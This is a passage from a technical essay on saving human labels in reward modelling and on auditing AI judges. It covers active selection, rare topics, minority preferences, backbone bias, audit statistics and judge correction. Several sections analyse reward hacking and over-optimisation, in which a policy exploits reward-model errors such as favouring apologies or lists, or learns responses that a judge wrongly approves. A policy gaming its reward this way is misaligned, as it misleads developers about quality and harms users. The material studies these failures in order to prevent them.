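The experiment started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, and a selection strategy chose about 2,000 for people to label. The table shows how much harmful content people found in the chosen samples.

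| Content | Random selection | Active selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | About 40% | 12 |

Over three rounds, that is about 40 hateful threats instead of two. The classifier improved more in every category than it did with random selection.

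The active strategy combined three sources: random samples, samples with high scores for a harmful category, and samples with scores near 0.5. Markov and colleagues don't report how much each source contributed, so the gains can't all be attributed to the uncertain cases near 0.5. High-scoring samples help find both harmful content and harmless text that the classifier confidently flags. But if the classifier confidently scores a hateful threat as safe, only the random samples can catch it, and hateful threats, at a rate of 0.03%, will rarely appear in them. The researchers also wrote templates that generated 69,000 corrective examples, which reduced errors such as an early version of the classifier confidently marking the phrase "black women" as hateful.

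OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used targeted selection to train a reward model for mathematics. People labelled convincing wrong answers, which are solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was incorrect. Selection did not depend on the reward model's uncertainty because an answer key identified these errors, but most chat prompts have no answer key.

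In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Google Research (2025) reported cutting the training data needed for an ad-safety classification task by up to 10,000-fold. According to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), a language model first labelled a large pool of examples. Clustering then found where the examples it had labelled positive overlapped with those it had labelled negative, and experts labelled the overlapping examples. In experiments, 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels and raised a model's agreement with experts by 55% to 65%.

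That is a 220- to 400-fold reduction, and the larger figure comes from production systems. The comparison changes both who labels and which cases they label, so some of the gain may come from the experts' greater accuracy. The experts might also never see a cluster of harmful ads that the first model had confidently labelled harmless, because the cluster could lie far from any overlap.

### How many labels a rare topic gets

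A method that uses a tenth as many labels has to pick examples of a rare topic at ten times their natural rate to label as many of them as before. Markov and colleagues' strategy would meet this requirement in every category. On Silcock and Löwe's hate speech task, discriminative selection picked hateful comments about the omitted groups at about 12 times their natural rate, and the least-confident rule picked them at three to four times their natural rate.

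Some of the largest savings in reward modelling come from methods that can't give rare topics extra labels. Asghari and colleagues choose a pair of responses within each prompt but don't choose among prompts, so each topic's share of the labels matches its share of the prompts. A topic that accounts for 0.1% of prompts would get about 200 of the 200,000 labels in a conventional pipeline, but about 20 of the 20,000 in theirs. Each of those 20 may be more informative, but not about mistakes that all the reward model's heads share.

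Melikidze and colleagues also label one pair per prompt, so they keep every topic. Their wide-gap rules favour pairs that the reward model ranks confidently, so labelling is more likely to uncover a confident mistake. Guo and colleagues' method discards 90% of the prompts, so it can remove a whole topic. If the existing reward model wrongly scores all the answers on a topic about equally, every prompt on that topic will have low variance, and the method may discard them all.

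As a safeguard, *D-CALM* (2023) proposes dividing the data into clusters and choosing some cases from each. Another safeguard is to reserve part of the labelling budget for random prompts. If a developer reserves 2,000 of 20,000 labels this way, a topic that makes up 1% of prompts gets about 20 of them. A topic that makes up 0.1% gets about two, and has a 14% chance of getting none.

The worry is therefore strongest when the starting labels miss a group, the model can't fit that group along with the others, and the rule chooses prompts by one model's confidence. It is much weaker when a few labels can teach the model about the group, or when the developer has another way to find errors, such as an answer key. A developer usually can't tell in advance which situation applies to a group that nobody has thought of.

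### Contested and minority preferences

On some prompts, people disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that people differed over length and taste, and often disagreed about how to format a response, whether the AI should refuse a request, and which of two refusals was better. Some of the prompts people disagree on therefore matter for safety.

Selection can give these prompts too many labels. Dasgupta and Hsu consider two clusters that each contain half the data. In the first, 5% of cases have the less common label, while the second is evenly split between two labels. Their selection method, which favours mixed clusters, takes ten times as many labels from the second. If the second cluster stays evenly split however finely the method divides it, those labels achieve nothing, and random choice would do better because it would take more labels from the first.

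Other ways to save labels can shrink a minority view's share of the training data. Suppose 85% of people prefer the longer response in each of 100 similar pairs. If a different person labels each pair, about 15 labels will favour the shorter response. Now suppose people label only 20 of the pairs, 17 for the longer response and three for the shorter. A reward model that learns the right probability, 0.85, will pass a confidence threshold of 0.8, so it will pseudo-label the other 80 pairs, always favouring the longer response. If the pseudo-labels count as much as human ones, the minority's share falls from 15% to 3%. An AI judge that always chose the majority's favourite would have the same effect.

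In either case, a policy trained to maximise the score might write the longer response nearly every time. But with 15 contrary labels the developer can see that people disagree, while with three the preference looks close to unanimous.

Collecting fewer labels can also reduce the number of people whose preferences are represented. The Skywork project used fewer than 20 annotators, while NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random group of 20 people has a 36% chance of including nobody who holds it. A random group of 6,400 would include about 320 people who do.

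These are calculations about what could happen. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare reward models' accuracy by topic, language and group at several label budgets, but many label-saving studies report mainly overall averages. Averages can hide declines, as in He and colleagues' results, where PairRM became less accurate on trickier conversations while its average accuracy rose. Accuracy also needs to be checked by language. Only about 5% of Markov and colleagues' training samples were in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously tested their classifier on those languages.

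### What the backbone supplies when labels are few

When labels provide little information about a question, a reward model's scores depend more on the language model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this in ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

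In answers to positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the Llama-based one ranked forms of "Freedom" first while the Gemma-based one ranked forms of "Love" first. The underlying language models already differed in the same direction before reward training.

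Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. More data narrowed the difference, and about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. With 77,000 pairs, the difference shrank for about the first third of training, then held steady. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs, although that group's training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities.

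A budget of 20,000 labels is near the bottom of the range that Christian and colleagues tested. They used ordinary datasets, so well-chosen comparisons might remove an inherited preference with fewer labels, but only if the acquisition rule selects comparisons that reveal the preference. An ensemble built on one backbone may not help, because its members can all inherit the same preference.

The experiment used very short responses to questions with no correct answer, so it doesn't show how many factual mistakes a reward model inherits. It also measured how much reward models differed from one another, not how much they differed from people. Two models can agree on a ranking even if most people would choose a different one.

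## What happens when a policy is trained against the remaining errors

A reward model can be right on nearly every comparison in a test set and still produce a bad policy. Training makes high-scoring responses more common even when their scores are wrong, so a few wrongly high scores can do more harm than their share of the data suggests. Researchers use the terms reward over-optimisation and reward hacking for cases where the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls.

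### How a rare error becomes a common response

Suppose that one in every 1,000 responses to a prompt is bad but gets the highest score, and that the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain the bad response, so the model is 99.8% accurate on random pairs. In best-of-n sampling, however, it picks the bad response whenever that response is among the n candidates. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

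| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking the bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(score / τ)

where τ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Suppose all the other responses have equal scores. If the bad response scores 3τ higher, its probability rises from 0.1% to 2%. A lead of 7τ raises it to 52%, and a lead of 10τ to 96%. The penalty therefore contains small scoring errors but not large ones.

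Training may take a very long time to reach that point. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, a response affects the update in proportion to its current probability, so a rare response has little influence at first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that scoring errors on sufficiently rare responses barely change the policy over a given length of training. But the proof requires these responses to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, and it assumes a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. The paper also shows that a wrongly low score for a mediocre response can speed up training by keeping the policy from settling on that response.

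A policy can still exploit a rare error when the error concerns a common feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that large errors can lie close to the starting policy, where training can exploit them without changing the policy much.

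### Low average error and high regret

Low prediction error in a reward model need not imply low regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for this point. For a given data distribution, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret. Penalties for moving away from a reference policy don't remove the problem.

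A simplified case shows why both statements hold. Let ε be the reward model's average error and δ the share of the data taken up by the rarest response, and suppose the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. It can choose a worse response over the best one only if the errors on those two responses add up to at least the quality lost. Each response makes up at least δ of the data, so

regret ≤ ε / δ

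In the 1-in-1,000 example, let quality run from 0 to 1, with the bad response worth 0 but scored 1. Then ε and δ are both 0.001, and the limit on regret is 1, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. A language model can write so many different responses that δ is practically zero, so average error alone gives no useful guarantee.

Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can also withstand very different amounts of optimisation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, whose scores follow two bell curves with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n sampling first helps and then harms. The highest wrong score catches up with the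 highest right score at roughly

n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, the reward model ranks 74% of right–wrong pairs correctly and n* is about 270,000. If it is 1.3, n* falls to about 260, but accuracy falls only to 73%, a difference that is easy to miss on a benchmark.

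In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine which reward model mistakes matter most under a KL penalty. Their formula implies that if a reward model reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, the policy's win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then falls towards 90% as optimisation increases. With a correct ranking, the win rate would approach 100%. Reversing the order of the worst tenth makes almost no difference.

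This seems to be a reason to spend labels on pairs of excellent responses. But in ActiveUltraFeedback, double Thompson sampling chose such pairs and did worse than random choice. *Chasing the Tail* avoids preference labels by having GPT-4.1 compare strong responses and turn the differences into written grading criteria. On health questions, refining the criteria in this way raised the policy's win rate from 21.7% to 34.4%, although GPT-4.1 was also the judge.

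### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments

Most experiments on over-optimisation use a method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. This let them measure "true" quality as often as they liked without paying for more human judgements.

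The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found

best-of-n: gold score = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

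Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but worse beyond the lengths it covers. Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. If a proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality on average, so quality would rise more slowly but never fall.

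They also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them barely raised the gold score. More labels than that gave a higher gold score and less over-optimisation, although α and β followed no simple formula. Training for four passes over the same labels was no better than training for one, but a single pass over four times as many labels was much better. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

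### How many labels a given amount of optimisation needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of the number of labels. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and s the standard deviation of true quality, they prove that

average gain in quality ≤ s·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, a rough measure of how much labels on one prompt help with another. The formula assumes that true quality follows a bell curve.

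According to this limit, when K is large, cutting the labels from 200,000 to 20,000 lowers the largest possible gain by 9% if p is 1 and by 21% if p is one in 1,000. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in line with log(pM). With a tenth as many labels, K should then be about 2.3 lower, which in best-of-n sampling means about a tenth as many candidates. A developer who uses fewer labels but optimises as much as before risks going past the peak.

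They tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score on 128 new prompts closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well. The researchers added labels by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more labels from the benefit of more topics. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of their quality, so active selection might do better.

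*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more reward hacking in best-of-n sampling when proxy reward models were trained on fewer or noisier labels. In some cases, true quality fell from the start.

None of these experiments compares human, AI and actively selected labels using the same number of labels. Another weakness, shared with Asghari and colleagues' experiment, is that one model both supplied the labels and judged the result. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup leaves out a second kind of over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits differences between the labels and what people want. With AI labels, those differences include the labelling model's own biases.

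### Labelling the policy's own outputs

One remedy is to collect new labels on responses from the current policy and retrain the reward model. Policy training then helps find the reward model's errors, because it makes the responses that the model overrates more common.

In the 1-in-1,000 example, about two of every 1,000 comparisons between the starting policy's responses would pair the bad response with a better one. Once the policy gives the bad response 52% of the time, about 500 would. But if training continues until it gives the bad response 96% of the time, only about 80 would, because most comparisons would then pair the bad response with itself, which reveals nothing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the current policy's outputs with those of a reference policy.

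Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling. A gold model simulated the labeller and provided comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy had moved far enough. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances.

Reward models trained only on the newest round of labels also prevented the collapse, although they had no more labels than the first-round model, so the improvement did not come only from having more labels. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked best. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained. The researchers restarted the policy from its original state each round. When they instead continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier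 over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns from adding rounds. If α and β stay constant, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to 16. Asghari and colleagues' system divides training much more finely, updating after every 64 labels, so it gets some protection against over-optimisation as well as saving labels.

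Fresh labels can correct a confident error that every member of an ensemble shares, because a person judges the response even when the ensemble is confident. But the person has to recognise the error. If the policy learns to give wrong drug doses in a convincing tone, people may prefer those answers and reinforce the mistake. Small rounds of random prompts also include few on rare topics, so they can miss errors there.

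Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, seek a similar benefit without new labels. They point out that when a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses may not produce the best model for judging a later policy. They therefore give old comparisons more weight if the current policy is more likely than the starting policy to write those responses. In theory, if both responses have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much.

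This method raised the win rate of a small summarisation policy from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a gold model as both labeller and judge. The weighting may explain less than half of the gain. To keep the weights stable, the researchers raised the probability ratios to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. They also let the policy move further by measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting can't correct an error if none of the original comparisons reveals it.

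### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Another remedy lowers the score of a response when the reward model is unsure of it. This needs no extra human labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

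adjusted score = −τ · log( average of e^(−r/τ) )

A very large τ gives the average and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from ten reward models, with τ = 1.

| Response | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average − variance/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
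| Good | Ten scores of 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad, and two models notice | Eight scores of 2, two of −2 | 1.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| Bad, and no model notices | Ten scores of 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Averaging still ranks the second response above the good one, while either penalty ranks the second response last. No rule catches the third. A penalty can also lower the score of an unusual but excellent response, because it depends on disagreement rather than error. The estimate of disagreement is also often poor. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five ensemble members, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%.

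Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion than earlier work with simulated labels. They used a larger reward model to judge the results of best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries. The win rate averaged 85.3% with a single reward model, and was 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that shared pretraining and 90.0% with five pretrained separately. The penalties added little, since a plain average usually did as well, or nearly as well, as any other rule for combining the scores. In reinforcement learning with separately pretrained ensembles, the larger model's scores seldom fell outright, but ratings from an independent AI judge showed more reward hacking.

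Some errors survived every ensemble because the members shared the preferences that caused them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list form. After training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they shared with the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

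A penalty on unusual responses can catch an error even when all the members share it, provided the error leads to strange text. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty that should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far a response's internal features lie from those of the starting model's responses. These penalties are less suited to the list problem, because a single answer in list form is ordinary. The change shows up only in how often the policy writes lists, which a developer can count without labels.

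## Measuring the errors in cases nobody labelled

A developer can count lists without asking anyone, but needs people who can recognise wrong drug doses to count them. Labels left over from active selection or routing give a poor estimate of how common such errors are, because those methods pick unusual cases on purpose. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI's real error rate was 12.3%. Someone who saw only the routed sentences would estimate 39.5%, and someone who also assumed that all the other sentences were right would estimate 5.8%.

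### Weighting by the chance of selection

Statisticians have long handled this problem with inverse-probability weighting. The developer gives every case some chance of a human check, records that chance, and weights each checked case by one divided by that chance. A checked case that had a 1 in 20 chance of being selected therefore counts as 20 cases.

Suppose an AI judge has labelled 1,000 pairs, and people check half of the doubtful ones and a twentieth of the confident ones, chosen at random within each group:

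| | Pairs | Chance of a check | Pairs checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Confident | 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

People found 32 errors in 140 checks, or 23%. The weighted estimate is 100 errors in 1,000 pairs, or 10%. Estimates made this way are right on average, but two of the 32 errors account for a large part of this one. If people had happened to find one or three such errors instead of two, the estimate would have been 8% or 12%.

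Most of the acquisition rules described earlier don't allow this correction, because they take only the top-ranked pairs. Every other pair has no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for that. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) showed how to sample cases at random, with uncertain cases more likely to be selected, and still calculate a valid confidence interval for the average.

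In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to labels chosen one at a time, with a model that can learn from each label before the next choice. They mix some uniform random choice into the selection rule, so every unlabelled case always has a chance of being chosen. They prove that their weighted estimate is unbiased after any number of labels, though it can still be noisy. On eight datasets, their method needed fewer labels than an older sequential method in the great majority of tests, but simpler designs, including uniform random sampling, sometimes did better.

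### Audit samples

The simplest design is an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random for human checking, with every case equally likely to be chosen whatever the system's confidence. The error rate in the sample estimates the overall error rate without any weights.

Often a small audit finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean audit at least 5% of the time is therefore the solution of

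(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

If 100 checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, divided by the number of checks.

| Random checks, all clean | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong labels this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
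| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The bound depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so the size of an audit should not be set as a fixed percentage. In RLTHF, Xu and colleagues check at most about 160 pairs with trusted labels. Even if people checked all 160 and agreed with GPT-4o every time, up to 1.9% of the trusted labels could be wrong. The check is still large enough to catch a gross misunderstanding, since people would find about 48 errors if GPT-4o had got 30% of those pairs wrong.

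Random checks can also easily detect confident errors that are as common as those in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was wrong on 7.6% of the sentences it kept. Checking a hundred of those sentences at random would have turned up about eight errors on average, with a 0.04% chance of finding none.

That assumes the checkers can recognise an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers would have made poor auditors, because their majority vote was right on only about 82% of the sentences that the AI kept. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have disagreed with it on about 23% of those sentences, three times its real error rate. If they had accepted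 the same false claims as the AI, the audit would have found too few errors. Auditors therefore need to be more accurate than the people who label training data, which makes each audit label more expensive.

### Rare categories

Random checks, like random training labels, include very few cases of a rare topic. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the data, 3,000 random checks would include about three cases of it on average. A stratified audit draws a set number of cases at random from each category. If people check 300 answers about drug interactions and find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that topic is 1%, however rare the topic is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on monitoring the safety of medicines, applies the rule to age and gender groups in the same way.

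The developer then calculates the overall error rate by weighting each category's rate by its share of the data. The invented reward model from the beginning was wrong on 10% of everyday requests and 50% of drug-interaction requests, and drug interactions made up 5% of the data. The table shows the expected results of 200 checks on a large dataset with those proportions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

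| Audit | Drug-interaction errors | Overall errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at random (about 10 on drug interactions) | 19% to 81% | 12%, give or take 4.5 points |
| 100 from each group | 40% to 60% | 12%, give or take 5.6 points |

The stratified audit makes the overall figure slightly less precise and the figure for drug interactions far more useful.

With many categories, some bounds will be wrong by chance. If a developer calculates separate 95% bounds for ten categories, the chance that at least one true error rate lies above its bound can be as high as 40%. To be 95% sure that all ten bounds hold, the developer has to use about 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

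Someone also has to think of the category and find the cases in it. If a classifier puts a question about grapefruit and heart medicine under cooking, the audit of drug interactions will miss it. If nobody has thought of a category, the random checks will cover it only in proportion to its share of all cases.

### Adding AI scores to an audit

An audit goes further if an AI judge has scored a large number of cases as well. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the AI's average score and uses the audit to correct it:

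estimate = mean AI score on the large set + mean of (human score − AI score) on the audit sample

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's responses are acceptable. The AI judge approves 82% of 10,000 responses. Both the judge and a person then assess another 400, drawn at random:

| | Person approves | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 280 | 40 |
| Judge rejects | 12 | 68 |

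People approve 292 of the 400, or 73%, and the judge approves 320, or 80%. The mean gap is −7 points, so the estimate is 82 − 7 = 75%. Its 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the developer would need about 600 human labels for the same precision.

The judge's leniency doesn't bias the estimate, because the audit measures it. The estimate's precision depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with people's from case to case. If the correlation is very weak, the correction can make the estimate noisier than one from the human labels alone. A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only one avoids this. In the example, the best weights are about 0.7 for the corrected estimate and 0.3 for the human-only one. They give an estimate of 74.4% and make the 400 labels as informative as about 680 would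 be on their own.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this weighted version when every verdict is a pass or a fail, the method treats the judge as a black box, and the cases come from uniform random sampling. However many AI scores are available, they multiply the value of the human labels by at most

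1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.43, so the 400 labels could never be worth more than about 700.

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model passes. Correction then helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge's verdicts are correct for 90 of the 100. A judge that approved every answer would agree just as often but supply no information. The most informative judge with the same agreement would reject all ten wrong answers and ten of the right ones, which would make each human label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A high agreement rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many human labels a judge can save. It doesn't rule out a large bias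 either, since a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can be 15 percentage points too generous or too harsh on average.

The limit applies to estimating a model's average score, not to training. The large savings in earlier sections show that AI labels can be worth much more in training.

Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the gain to slightly above two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but it stayed below two for stronger models.

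The limit is higher if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can make human labels worth up to four times as much. Such judges are plausible for mathematics with an answer key or code that a program can test, but less so for a new model's answers to open questions, since the model may well be better than any available judge. Stratified sampling could also help somewhat, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests on leading models, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

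### How many human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a planning formula. Suppose an evaluation should be as precise as n* human ratings. If an AI judge rates N cases and people rate a random share π of them, the design reaches that precision when

N / n* = 1 + (1 − ρ²)·(1 − π)/π

When ρ² = 0.7, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 AI ratings are as precise as 200 human ratings alone. More AI ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed towards a minimum of n*·(1 − ρ²), which is 60 for n* = 200.

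A ρ² of 0.7 exceeds the limit in Dorner and colleagues' theorem for a pass-or-fail judge that is no better than the model. With ρ² = 0.5, the same formula requires 105 human ratings, and the minimum is 100. Developers also have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, which requires more human ratings.

Kim also considers a judge that predicts human ratings well on one half of the cases (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly on the other (0.3). To match 200 human ratings, a design that also uses 1,000 AI ratings needs at least 94 human ratings, with 33 in the half where the judge is reliable and 61 in the other. It needs about 101 if people rate the same share of each half. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, so stratifying saves few labels. The better reason to stratify is to learn about each category separately.

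The choice of cases can matter more when the aim is to measure how well a judge agrees with people. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing which cases people should rate. They report estimates of agreement up to 41% more precise than those from random choice.

### When the policy changes

An audit goes out of date as the policy's responses change. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones. When half the policy's responses are good, the judge approves 60%, and an audit shows that this is 10 points too high. Later, 80% of the responses are good and the judge approves 78%. Subtracting the old 10 points gives 68%, so the policy seems to have improved by 18 points when it has improved by 30.

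Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this by using the audit to estimate the judge's two accuracy rates instead of its average gap:

estimate = (share approved + accuracy on bad responses − 1) / (accuracy on good responses + accuracy on bad responses − 1)

The new figures give (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.80, which is correct. The method works as long as the judge approves good and bad responses at the same rates as before. A policy that has learned to exploit the judge breaks that assumption, because its bad responses are the kind the judge approves. Only new human labels on the current policy's responses would show the change.

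This correction also requires an accurate judge. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be more than about 85% accurate before the method can be more precise than using the same human labels directly on the test cases. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for the judge.

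### Judges whose accuracy varies

A single pair of accuracy rates can hide large differences between kinds of case. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, group responses by the judge's confidence and estimate the rates separately for each group. These estimates can be very inaccurate when a group has few human labels, so the researchers restrict the rates to ranges that are plausible given those labels. This adds a small bias but reduces the noise by more. When they estimated how often a small chat model gave unsafe responses, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative, and the improvement was largest with the fewest labels.

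They also show that false alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, and a judge flags all 100 along with 2% of the safe ones, for a total of 298. A developer who believes the false-alarm rate is 1% will conclude that about 200 responses are unsafe, twice the real number. A one-point mistake about the share of unsafe responses the judge catches would change the estimate by only about one response. A developer measuring a rare failure therefore needs plenty of human labels on acceptable responses.

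Some biases can't be measured from a judge's comparisons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies the common practice of adding a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula and subtracting it to get a "debiased" score. Suppose a judge's verdicts put a long answer one point above a short one. The long answer may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the judge added a point for length, or the long one may be a point worse and the judge added two. These explanations all predict the same result for every possible comparison, so more comparisons can't distinguish between them. The paper confirms this on 48 sets of real judges' verdicts, where even 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The "debiased" score comes from an assumption, usually that length is unrelated to quality.

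Extra information can settle the matter. A developer can have the judge compare the same content written at two lengths, so that any preference must be bias, or can test the correction on a few items whose quality people have established. With at least ten such items, the test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But Xu and colleagues put the upper bound on its failure rate at 6%, rather than the 0.05% given by the formula 3/n, presumably because the trials reused a few dozen sets of verdicts. Similarly, an audit that makes a thousand checks on variations of 50 prompts gives much less evidence than one that makes a thousand checks on separate prompts.

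### Correcting the training itself

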